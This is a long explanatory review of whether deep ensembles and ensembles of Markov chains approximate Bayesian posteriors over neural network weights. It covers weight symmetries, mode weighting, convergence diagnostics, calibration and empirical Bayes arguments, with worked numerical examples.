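# Ensembles of Trained Networks and Markov Chains as Approximate Bayesian Posteriors

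## Posteriors over network weights, and how ensembles stand in for them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Ordinary training produces one setting of those weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over all possible settings, and it averages over that distribution to make a prediction for a new input. This is useful because a finite dataset is usually consistent with many settings. Two networks can fit the same training images equally well and still make different predictions for the next image, which someone who keeps only one of them can't see.

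Nobody can compute the full average over the posterior for networks of useful size, so practitioners train several networks from different random starting points, or run several random walks through the space of weights, and average the predictions. Researchers disagree about what this average represents and how far to trust its uncertainty estimates.

### From prior to prediction

Write θ for the complete list of weights and D for the training data, a set of inputs x with their labels y. The modeller first chooses a prior p(θ), a distribution over weights that makes no use of the data. Most often each weight gets an independent normal distribution centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the labels in the training set; for a classifier it is the product, over all training examples, of the probability on the correct label. Bayes'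 rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The denominator does not depend on θ and only makes the total probability equal one.

Ordinary training is closely related to this formula. It usually minimises a loss with a penalty on large weights. *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (Schlager, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a squared penalty of strength λ matches a normal prior with variance 1/(2λ). The penalised loss is then the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant, so a minimum of the loss is a peak of the posterior.

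To predict the label y of a new input x, the Bayesian averages the predictions of all weight settings, each counted by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The integral has no closed form because the network's output is a complicated nonlinear function of its weights. The integral also has one dimension per weight, and the smallest network in the experiments of Schlager and colleagues has about 10,000 weights. A grid with just two values per weight would have 2^10,000 points, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

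The standard way to approximate such an integral is Monte Carlo, which draws M weight settings from the posterior and averages their predictions. The difficulty is then in drawing the samples. The most trusted method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses gradients of the posterior to make long moves through weight space. Izmailov and colleagues ran the largest such experiment on a neural network in 2021, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs. The experiment used 512 specialised processors and, according to *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), took more than 60 million passes through the data.

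### Copies of one function, and modes that predict differently

The posterior of a neural network is difficult to handle because it has a great many modes as well as a high dimension. Modes are local peaks, each surrounded by a region of high probability. Some are only relabellings of one another, while others represent different functions.

A layer of H hidden units with the tanh activation has H! × 2^H equivalent weight settings, all of which make the network compute the same function. The factor 2^H arises because tanh is an S-shaped function that satisfies tanh(−a) = −tanh(a). Reversing the sign of a unit's bias and of every weight into and out of the unit therefore leaves the network's output unchanged, and each unit can be reversed independently. The factor H! is the number of ways to reorder the units along with their weights, which also leaves the output unchanged. For H = 10 the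 total is 3,628,800 × 1,024, or about 3.7 billion. For H = 128 it is 1.31 × 10^254, according to *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023). In a network with several hidden layers, the totals for each layer multiply.

The more common ReLU activation, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, has a different symmetry. Multiplying the weights into a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number does not change the network's output. These equivalent settings form a continuous family, but they are not equally probable because a normal prior favours small weights. In *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) took a set of small trained networks, computed the smallest-weight version of each,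 and found that training with a weight penalty had never reached it.

For the exact copies, the arithmetic of the posterior predictive is forgiving. All of them make the same prediction, and under a prior that ignores order and sign they all have the same posterior density. Wiese and colleagues use this to cut the weight space into K equal pieces, where K is the number of copies, and to write the whole integral as K times the integral over a single piece S:

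p(y | x, D) = K ∫_S p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The formula leaves out only a negligible set of borderline cases. A sampler that correctly covers one piece gives the same prediction as one that covers all 3.7 billion. The 2019 paper *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* treats the copies as a waste of computing time, which they are for a sampler that struggles to move between them. Wiese and colleagues consider them harmless, since samples can stay scattered over different copies without affecting the average.

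Laurent and colleagues proved that if the starting weights within each layer are independent and identically distributed, gradient descent is equally likely to reach every reordered copy of a network. So these reordering symmetries do not bias an ensemble of trained networks either.

Posterior modes can also compute different functions. Wiese and colleagues sampled a network with a single hidden layer of three tanh units on two synthetic datasets, then mapped all the equivalent copies onto one another. This left one mode on one dataset and three on the other. Each of the three was a different curve through the same points, so an approximation around one mode would have missed the other two.

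When modes disagree, the prediction depends on the share of posterior probability assigned to each. Suppose one mode holds 80% of the posterior probability and predicts "yes" with probability 0.9, while another holds 20% and predicts "yes" with probability 0.1. The posterior predictive probability of "yes" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, whereas an equal average gives 0.5. The correct shares depend on each mode's local evidence, which is the integral of prior times likelihood over the mode's region and so reflects the peak's width as well as its height.

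Large networks appear to have a vast number of these functionally different solutions. Laurent and colleagues measured how far each pair of 1,000 independently trained copies of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, diverged on test images from CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset. The divergence barely varied from pair to pair, and they found no sign that any two networks had converged on the same function. A network with only 392 parameters, trained to read handwritten digits, produced slightly more near-duplicates.

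An ensemble of five or ten networks is therefore a very small sample, and can easily miss rare modes. Wiese and colleagues considered a case with three modes that an independent run reaches with probabilities 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Their general bound gives 1,274 runs to find all three with 99% probability, but it is loose, and a direct calculation gives 56. Five runs would still miss the rarest mode about two times in three. The 0.08 is also only the chance that a run from a random start reaches that mode, which may differ from the mode's posterior probability.

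### Deep ensembles

The simpler of the two constructions comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Each network outputs a probability distribution: class probabilities for a classifier, a mean and a variance for a network that predicts a number. The training loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the stated distribution equals the true one. The usual log-likelihood qualifies. One draws M sets of random starting weights, with M = 5 as the default, and trains each network separately on the entire dataset in its own shuffled order. An optional extra is adversarial training, which adds inputs nudged slightly in a direction that raises the loss. At prediction time the members count equally:

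p_ens(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, θₘ)

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each member on its own random resample of the data, as older ensemble methods do, but performance got worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and networks do better with more data. The members of a standard deep ensemble therefore all train on the full dataset and differ only through the randomness of training, mainly the starting weights and the order of the examples.

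They offered this as a non-Bayesian method. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes some setting of the model's parameters is the true one and gradually selects it. An ensemble instead combines models, which can help under misspecification, when no setting matches the process that produced the data.

The formula nevertheless looks Bayesian, and Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, write it in a way that brings out the likeness. Let δ stand for a point mass, a distribution that puts all its probability on one setting. The ensemble is then the exact average under

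π_ens(θ) = (1/M) Σₘ δ(θ − θₘ)

Like an ensemble, a Monte Carlo estimate of the posterior predictive averages M predictions. Monte Carlo draws the weights θₘ from the posterior, while the ensemble takes them from the end points of M training runs. The ensemble therefore has no spread around any peak, and it weights each peak by the fraction of runs that ended there, regardless of how much probability the posterior puts on it.

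### Ensembles of chains

A Markov chain is a sequence of random steps in which each new position depends only on the current one. Markov chain Monte Carlo uses a stepping rule that has the posterior as its stationary distribution, which means that if the chain's position follows the posterior now, it will still do so after the next step. If the chain runs long enough, the share of time it spends in any region approaches that region's posterior probability. A chain mixes when it moves through the whole posterior fast enough for this to happen within the length of the run. A chain that starts in a mode surrounded by a wide region of low probability may never leave it, which is why people run several chains.

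In Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Train K networks from different random starting points. These already form a deep ensemble.
2. Start one chain at each trained network and run it for 50,000 warm-up steps, which serve to tune the sampler and do not count as samples.
3. Run each chain for another 10,000 steps and keep S of the positions, spaced out to save memory.
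4. Pool all K × S positions and average their predictions with equal weight.

Chains that begin at a peak still need a warm-up to move out to where most of the probability lies. In high dimensions, almost none of it is near the peak, because the volume of space grows so quickly with distance from the peak. For example, nearly all draws from a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions lie about 100 units from the centre.

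Sommer and colleagues divide the remaining error into three parts. Initialisation error comes from chains that still depend on their starting points, Monte Carlo error from the finite number of draws, and discretisation error from the finite step size, which shifts the stationary distribution slightly away from the posterior. A classical accept-or-reject test after each step would remove the discretisation error, but it requires smaller steps as the number of weights grows. They omit the test and keep the step size small enough that the shift is minor.

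This two-stage scheme, also known as a Bayesian deep ensemble, is current practice. Schlager and colleagues ran it in 2026 with 4 to 10 chains on networks of 10,000 to 10.8 million weights, and they describe the chains as exploring the "local basins of attraction" around the trained solutions. (The basin of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting points from which training ends there.) The chains capture the spread around each mode, which a deep ensemble does not. But with K chains of equal length, each chain supplies 1/K of the pooled samples. If no chain crosses from one mode to another, a mode's total share is therefore the fraction of training runs that landed in it, as in a deep ensemble.

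The usual check on mixing is R-hat. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, give its standard form. For any single quantity, take M chains of N draws each. Let W be the average variance within a chain, and let B be N times the variance of the chains' means. Then

R-hat = √( [ (N−1)/N × W + B/N ] / W )

If all the chains sample the same distribution, their means are nearly equal and R-hat is close to 1. Suppose instead that two long chains stay in separate modes, one around −3 and the other around +3, each with variance 1. The variance of the two means is then 18, and R-hat is √19, about 4.4.

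Practitioners usually split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, which exposes slow drift. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains, widely spread starting points and an R-hat threshold of 1.01. The older threshold of 1.1 was too lax. In their simulations, the traditional R-hat stayed well below 1.1 even when one chain in four had only a third of the correct variance. To catch such failures, they compute R-hat on ranks instead of raw values, and also on distances from the median.

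An R-hat near 1 does not prove that the chains have mixed. If both chains in the example had started near +3, R-hat would have been about 1 and the mode at −3 would have been missed. Symmetry causes the opposite mistake, because two chains in relabelled copies of one mode can produce a large R-hat on the weights even though their predictions agree. For a neural network, it makes more sense to compute R-hat on predictions, though chains pass even that test only in some cases.

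### Measuring the uncertainty that comes out

Few people who use an ensemble see the posterior, so they judge the ensemble by its predictions. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% probability turn out to be correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated on a question where half the answers are yes, but the forecasts don't help distinguish the yes cases from the no cases.

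The log predictive density combines both concerns. It is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the averaged prediction puts on the true answer, and higher is better. For G sampled weight settings it equals

log [ (1/G) Σ_g p(y | x, θ_g) ]

An ensemble's test log-likelihood is calculated by averaging its members' predicted probabilities and then taking the logarithm. If two members give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the answer is yes, their separate scores, in natural logarithms, are −0.11 and −2.30, with a mean of −1.20, while the averaged prediction of 0.5 scores −0.69. An ensemble can never score below the mean of its members on this measure, which explains part of its appeal. However, a good score is weak evidence about the posterior. *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) left test log-likelihood out of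 its main comparisons because a higher value need not mean a more accurate approximation of the posterior.

Many applications also call for a division of the uncertainty by source. Aleatoric uncertainty is unpredictability in the outcome itself, which more data of the same kind would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is due to limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The common way to separate them uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is zero for a certain outcome and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, state the split:

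I(y; θ | x, D) = H( E[p(y | x, θ)] ) − E[ H(p(y | x, θ)) ]

E denotes the average over the posterior. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much uncertainty about the label would fall, on average, if we knew the correct weights.

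The two members with 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.53 bits count as epistemic. If both members instead gave 0.5, the average and the total would stay the same, but all of the uncertainty would be aleatoric. This split suggests that more data would help only in the first case, but the averaged prediction alone does not distinguish the two cases.

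For a deep ensemble, people substitute the M members for the posterior and compute the same expression. The result is the mutual information under π_ens, which puts an equal point mass on each member. It measures disagreement, the variation among the members' predictions at one input, and it approximates the Bayesian quantity only to the extent that π_ens resembles the posterior. If every member learned the same function, the estimate would be zero however uncertain the true posterior was.

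### Three things that "guarantee" can mean

Work on Bayesian neural networks uses the word "guarantee" for three claims that do not imply one another.

A sampler converges to the posterior over weights if the distribution of its draws approaches p(θ | D) as the number of draws grows without limit. One can usually prove this for Markov chain Monte Carlo, but Vehtari and colleagues stress that there are rarely strong guarantees after any finite time, when the behaviour of a chain can be "almost arbitrarily bad". As a deep ensemble gains members, its average also converges, but to the average over the outcomes of training.

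A method that outputs intervals or sets of labels has 90% coverage if they contain the truth in 90% of cases. Even the exact posterior does not ensure this when the model is misspecified, and approximate samples can fall far short of it. When Sheinkman and Wade tested networks on inputs outside the range of the training data, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produced such narrow intervals for wide networks that coverage fell to almost zero, even though the method has a convergence proof. Its intervals were also too narrow within the training range, and they suggested poor mixing as a possible cause there.

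A bound on expected loss limits the average penalty on new data. It is typically a number, computed from the training set, that the expected loss will not exceed with a probability of, say, 95% over the random choice of that set. The loss might be the error rate or the negative log predictive density. The bound can apply to a predictor that bears no resemblance to the posterior. Because it concerns an average over inputs, a classifier with a proven error rate below 5% may still be confidently wrong on every image of one particular kind.

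## The view that ensembles are good approximate posteriors

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods. The best-known case for seeing deep ensembles as Bayesian is Wilson and Izmailov's *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), which argued that a deep ensemble approximates the posterior predictive, often better than methods that are called Bayesian. They answered their critics in an essay, *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2021).

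### An integral on a small budget

Proponents of this view argue that the user needs the posterior predictive, and that the posterior over weights is only a means to it. For a large network, the user can practically evaluate p(y | x, θ) at perhaps 10 to 100 settings of the weights, by the essay's estimate. The task is therefore numerical integration, and the main decision is where to put the points.

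Wilson and Izmailov want to average networks that come from regions with a lot of posterior probability and that compute different functions, because a second network that predicts the same as the first adds almost nothing to the average. Random draws from the posterior can waste evaluations on near-duplicates. Training from several random starts usually gives low-loss networks in different basins of attraction, so it tends to meet both requirements.

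The rival methods they had in mind describe the posterior with a single Gaussian. Variational inference adjusts a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, to match the posterior as closely as possible. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to one peak, using the peak's height and curvature. Both methods draw all their samples from around one solution.

A small example shows when the argument works. Suppose the posterior has three modes, A, B and C, whose networks give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 on a yes-or-no question, and that predictions do not vary within a mode. The table compares two ways the posterior might divide its probability among the modes.

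| Shares of A, B, C | Posterior predictive | One network from each mode | Many samples from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.585 | 0.533 | 0.900 |
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.878 | 0.533 | 0.900 |

In the top row, three networks miss the correct answer by 0.05, while samples from A miss it by 0.32 no matter how many one draws. The three networks are also more accurate than three exact draws from the posterior, which have a typical error of 0.16 because they land in three different modes only 21% of the time. In the bottom row, the ensemble misses by 0.34 and the samples from A miss by 0.02.

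So the argument works only if predictions differ more between modes than within them and the modes hold roughly similar shares of the probability. An ensemble also has an advantage over exact draws only if there are few modes. Laurent and colleagues found no two ResNet-18 networks that had converged on the same function. With that many modes, exact draws would rarely land in the same one either, unless a few modes held most of the probability.

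### Whether separate runs learn different functions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, had already studied how much predictions differ within and between training runs. They used "mode" to mean a distinct function, so relabelled copies of a network counted as one mode. They saved networks at intervals during a single run, trained others from new random starts, and measured the fraction of test images to which each pair of networks gave different labels.

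A bad network disagrees with a good one simply by making mistakes, so Fort and colleagues plotted disagreement against accuracy. Networks from independent runs disagreed widely but were about equally accurate. Networks from late in one run gave similar labels even when their weights were far apart. Sampling around a finished solution could produce more disagreement, but it lowered accuracy.

This was good evidence that new starting points find new functions. It did not measure how much posterior probability each function holds.

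Later work weakened the idea that a single basin contains little variety. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) built ensembles whose members all lay in one basin. These did worse than ordinary deep ensembles, but distillation, which here meant training the members to reproduce the predictions of networks from other basins, recovered much of the lost performance. One basin can therefore hold quite varied functions, although finding them relied on networks from other basins. Retraining from random starts is still the simplest way to get variety.

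Wilson and Izmailov (2020) tested the argument directly on a regression problem with 120 data points, using a network with three hidden layers of ten units each. They approximated the true posterior predictive by pooling 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one must move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into another. The distance fell quickly as the ensemble gained members. For variational inference with a single Gaussian, it stayed about the same regardless of the number of samples, and the predictions were far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data.

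One of the paper's published reviews from NeurIPS (2020), a machine learning conference, raised serious doubts about this experiment. Every chain in the reference started from a trained network, so the reference resembled a deep ensemble by construction, and nobody had shown that the chains had converged. The reviewer also thought that the natural competitor to an ensemble of networks was an ensemble of variational approximations. The network's prior was also a poor match for the problem, because its standard deviation was 100 times that of the weights that generated the data.

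The essay repeated the comparison with a new reference of ten chains, each with 500 samples, and reached the same conclusion. It also cited the large CIFAR-10 experiment, in which deep ensembles came closer to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than variational inference did. These results partly answer the objection about the reference, but not the one about the rival method, because both comparisons use a variational method confined to one mode.

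### When modes change the prediction

Two separate modes in weight space need not produce two peaks in the prediction. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) found a setting in which they could calculate the distribution of the prediction exactly. Most of their experiments use a network with one hidden layer of p units. The p weights out of that layer have a normal prior, but the weights into it can take only J values, Θ₁ to Θ_J, which the modeller fixes in advance.

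For any one candidate Θⱼ, the network is just a linear regression on the outputs of the hidden units. Its posterior predictive is a normal distribution with a known mean mⱼ(x) and variance sⱼ²(x). The full posterior predictive is a weighted mixture of these:

p(y | x, D) = Σⱼ cⱼ N(y; mⱼ(x), sⱼ²(x)), where cⱼ = ρⱼLⱼ / Σₖ ρₖLₖ

Here ρⱼ is the prior probability of candidate j, and Lⱼ is its marginal likelihood, the probability density of the training labels after averaging over the outgoing weights. The formula gives each candidate its correct weight, which an ordinary ensemble does not do.

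Fisher and Marzouk drew 200,000 candidates from a normal distribution, gave them equal prior probability, and counted those with a posterior weight above one in a million. They varied the number of inputs d, the number of training examples n and the width p. With ten inputs, up to 98% of the candidates exceeded that weight in several settings. With 100 or 1,000 inputs and n close to p, often only one candidate did, and the prediction had a single peak.

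The last layer explains this. When p is much larger than n, the outgoing weights can fit the data for almost any Θ, so many candidates do well. When n is much larger than p, no candidate fits the data and many are about equally bad. Near n = p, one or a few happen to fit far better than the rest, so an equal average over the candidates would be badly wrong, as in the bottom row of the table.

Random draws might miss good candidates, so Fisher and Marzouk also constructed 1,000 candidates with the same high marginal likelihood. None was a relabelled or rescaled copy of another, and they still made different predictions for new inputs, even when n equalled p. A continuous prior might contain more candidates that fill the gaps between the peaks, but an approximation based on one candidate would still understate the uncertainty.

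These results support Wilson and Izmailov's view that several modes are needed. They do not support equal weights as a general rule, because the correct weights were nearly equal in some settings and extremely uneven in others.

### Equal weights

One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether unequal weights would help. Wilson and Izmailov reply in their essay that the question makes no sense under numerical integration, where the points need not be samples from the posterior. They add that the weights should be close to equal anyway, because different training runs end at very similar losses and the posterior has a similar shape around each solution.

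The answer from numerical integration is weak. An equally weighted average is correct when the points are random draws from the posterior. If they are chosen another way, each point needs a weight proportional to the posterior probability of the region it represents, which is why standard rules for numerical integration have weights.

The answer that trained networks have similar losses is an empirical claim, and people can easily overestimate how similar two losses are. Software usually reports the average loss per training example, whereas the posterior depends on the total. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a difference of 0.001 in the average penalised loss is a difference of 50 in the total. The higher peak then has e^50 (about 5 × 10^21) times the posterior density of the lower one. The widths of the two peaks may offset this difference or make it larger. Two networks that look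 equally good during training can therefore have very different posterior weights.

### Width around each point

A deep ensemble also leaves out the spread of the posterior around each solution. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, state the assumptions needed for the ensemble formula to be Bayesian. Their derivation has three steps and considers a network that predicts a normal distribution for y with mean η(x) and variance σ²(x).

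1. Train each network to minimise the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty of ½λ‖θ‖². Each solution is then a peak of the posterior under a normal prior with variance 1/λ.
2. Replace the posterior with π_ens, the equal mixture of point masses at the M solutions.
3. Put this mixture into the integral for the posterior predictive. The result is an equal mixture of the M predicted normal distributions, which is the formula of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues.

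The variance of the combined prediction is

(1/M) Σₘ [ (ηₘ(x) − η̄(x))² + σₘ²(x) ]

where η̄(x) is the average of the members' means. The squared differences are the epistemic part and the σₘ² terms are the aleatoric part. The derivation makes the assumptions clear, but it does not justify the replacement in step 2, which one could make with any set of trained networks.

Hoffmann and Elster themselves call the point masses a crude approximation. They replace each one with a narrow Gaussian over the weights of the last layer and choose its variance γₘ by variational inference after ordinary training. This leaves the average prediction unchanged and adds to the epistemic variance a term equal to γₘ times the squared length of the gradient of η with respect to those weights.

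In a test with 200 noisy points from a known curve, the 95% intervals of a ten-member ensemble contained the true curve at fewer than 60% of the test inputs. The extended version's intervals contained it everywhere, so they were somewhat too wide. Both versions predicted new noisy observations well because noise made up most of the uncertainty. On real data, the extra term mattered mainly when data were scarce. For a five-member ensemble trained on 437 aquatic toxicity examples, the term raised the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance from 0.030 to 0.088. On a song dataset with 463,715 examples, the ratio stayed at 0.024.

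These findings qualify the essay's claim that the end points of training are "typical points" of the posterior. Training ends near the peak of a mode, where almost none of the mode's probability lies. Using the peak does little harm if predictions are nearly constant across the mode, but Hoffmann and Elster's intervals show that this can fail on small datasets.

Wilson and Izmailov's own remedy for the missing width is MultiSWAG. It builds on a method from Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, called SWAG. As *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) describes it, SWAG first trains a network normally. It then continues with a high or cyclical learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around the solution, and fits a Gaussian to the positions they visit. MultiSWAG does this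 for K independent runs and mixes the Gaussians equally:

q(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ N(θ; θ̂ₖ, Σ̂ₖ)

Here θ̂ₖ is the average position in run k and Σ̂ₖ is the fitted covariance. Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 networks from each Gaussian. Training took no longer than for a deep ensemble, but prediction needed 20 times as many networks. On CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise and other corruptions, MultiSWAG had a better log-likelihood than deep ensembles when there were few training runs or the corruption was severe. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the gap was small for some corruptions once there were ten runs. Another noted that Maddox and colleagues had already combined three SWAG models, so the main contribution was the testing.

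A further experiment suggests that the separate training runs contributed more than the spread of weights around each solution. As networks get wider, their test error can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Wilson and Izmailov trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels shuffled. A single SWAG model still showed the rise, but MultiSWAG did not. Plain deep ensembles didn't show it either, and their accuracy was only about 1 to 2% lower than MultiSWAG's.

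Later evidence on width is mixed. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* ranked five methods across several datasets, and plain deep ensembles came first on both log predictive density and calibration at 10 and 20 members. At 20 members, almost all the ensembles with added width did worse than plain ones. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) found that ensembles with randomness inside each member came closer to a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference than plain ensembles did. A better approximation of the posterior may therefore not give better test scores.

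### Convergence, and what counts as Bayesian

One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether an ensemble recovers the true posterior as the number of members grows without limit. Wilson and Izmailov concede in their essay that it does not. They reply that people call the Laplace approximation and ordinary variational inference Bayesian, even though neither converges to the true posterior however many samples one draws. Markov chain Monte Carlo can converge, but for large networks people usually run it on random subsets of the data, which can bias it, and keep only a handful of samples. Since every practical method is approximate, Wilson and Izmailov place them all on a spectrum according to how closely they match the exact posterior predictive.

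Wilson and Izmailov also answer the original argument for calling deep ensembles non-Bayesian, which was that an ensemble combines models instead of selecting one. They accept that some ensembles work this way, but argue that deep ensembles do not, because their members are all attempts to maximise the same posterior. As more data narrow the posterior to one solution, the ensemble should narrow to that solution too.

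This is persuasive as an argument about what to call deep ensembles. If they are closer to the exact answer than variational inference is, their success is no evidence against Bayesian methods. The argument is less helpful to someone deciding whether to train 50 networks instead of 5. In the top row of the table, an ensemble whose runs reach the three modes equally often will settle at 0.533 as members are added, not at 0.585.

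*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes a deep ensemble as a "very rough Monte Carlo estimate" of the posterior. It adds that the ensemble can converge to true posterior samples if training includes a repulsion term that pushes the members apart. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) finds no formal justification for standard deep ensembles comparable to those for variational inference and sampling.

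Users also do not always want a closer approximation. Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge that deep ensembles can generalise better than exact Bayesian averaging when the test data differ slightly in distribution from the training data. Fisher and Marzouk found that, in their constructed examples, the exact predictive distribution did not narrow as the network and dataset grew in proportion, and they suspect it may be poorly calibrated.

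## The view that ensembles are exact under other assumptions

Wilson and Izmailov treat a deep ensemble as an approximation to a posterior whose prior the modeller chose in advance. Two papers from 2025 make different assumptions. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues use the data to choose the prior, which can make the ensemble an exact posterior. Jain and Bates compare the ensemble with the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by refitting a model to altered versions of its data.

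### A prior learned from the data

Empirical Bayes is the name for methods that use the data to choose the prior. The usual criterion is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over a candidate prior π:

p_π(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) π(θ) dθ

Modellers normally search a small family of priors, such as normal distributions with different variances, but Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues allow the prior to be any probability distribution over the weights.

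Their argument starts from a type of prior that the data cannot change. Suppose π puts all its probability on weight settings that have the same likelihood c. Bayes' rule then gives

π(θ | D) = c π(θ) / ∫ c π(θ) dθ = π(θ)

because c cancels and π integrates to one. The posterior therefore equals the prior.

The main result concerns the objective that variational inference maximises, a lower bound on the logarithm of the marginal likelihood:

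L(q, π) = E_q[ log p(D | θ) ] − KL(q ‖ π)

Here q is a candidate posterior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from π. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Some weight setting reaches the maximum likelihood c*, and c* is positive.
- The prior can be any distribution over the weights.
- The family of candidate posteriors is flexible enough to include the true posterior for any prior that maximises the marginal likelihood.

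Their proposition states that a pair (q, π) maximises L exactly when q = π and q puts all its probability on weight settings that reach c*.

The first term of L is an average of log-likelihoods, so it is at most log c*, and equals log c* only if q puts all its probability on the maximisers. The second term subtracts a quantity that is never negative and is zero only if q = π. The largest possible value of L is therefore log c*, which L reaches only if both conditions hold.

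If every member of a deep ensemble reaches c*, then π_ens, the equal mixture of point masses on the members, meets both conditions. It is an optimal prior and its own posterior, so the ensemble's average prediction is an exact posterior predictive. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles are the only Bayesian neural networks that average exactly over their posterior.

### Many exact answers

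The proposition does not require the networks to be weighted equally. Suppose two networks both reach c* and give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A prior that puts half its probability on each is optimal, but so is a prior that puts 99% on the first. The exact posterior predictive probability of "yes" can be any number from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on which optimal prior one picks. A single network also satisfies the proposition, with a posterior that leaves no uncertainty about the network's parameters. So exactness in this sense can't explain why five networks predict better than one.

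Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that infinitely many priors are optimal whenever the likelihood has more than one maximiser, and that their result does not identify which of these gives the best uncertainty estimates. They also accept that one could object that such priors "trivialize Bayesian inference". They suggest looking for the most diverse optimal prior, or for one concentrated near the maximisers instead of exactly on them, but do not develop a method for either.

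The marginal likelihood can't distinguish between these priors. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that it depends on how well individual posterior samples fit the training data, on average, and on how much the posterior has narrowed from the prior. It doesn't reward differences between samples' predictions that improve the averaged prediction, so a prior that covers one mode can score as well as a prior that covers many. Choosing the weights requires another criterion, such as local evidence under a fixed prior or performance on held-out data.

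### A prior that has already seen the answers

A prior normally expresses what the modeller assumes before seeing the labels, whereas π_ens consists of networks that have already fitted them. Empirical Bayes always uses the data twice in this way. This does little harm when the family of priors is small, but the uncertainty can disappear entirely when the family is unlimited.

Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012), in *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, give a simple example. The data are n measurements of an unknown quantity θ with normal noise of known variance σ², and the prior on θ is normal with mean m and variance τ². Maximizing the marginal likelihood over m alone, with τ² fixed, gives a posterior variance of 1/(1/τ² + n/σ²). With 25 measurements and σ = τ = 1, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.2, which is reasonable. Maximizing over both m and τ² sets m to the sample average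 and τ² to zero. The posterior is then a single point, with no uncertainty about θ even though the measurements are noisy. Petrone and colleagues conclude that such families of priors "should not be used" with this procedure.

The prior in the ensemble result is even more flexible. It avoids collapsing to a single point only because many weight settings can maximise a neural network's likelihood. The remaining uncertainty is over which of these equally good settings to use. Settings that fit the data slightly less well get no probability, even though an ordinary posterior would include them.

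Petrone and colleagues also describe a case in which more data do not help empirical Bayes. Any fixed prior that gives every possible value some probability eventually leads to the right answer, but the empirical Bayes posterior follows the maximum-likelihood estimate, which diverges. They prove that empirical Bayes converges to the truth under stronger conditions on the likelihood, so the example shows a risk of flexible priors but does not refute empirical Bayes in general.

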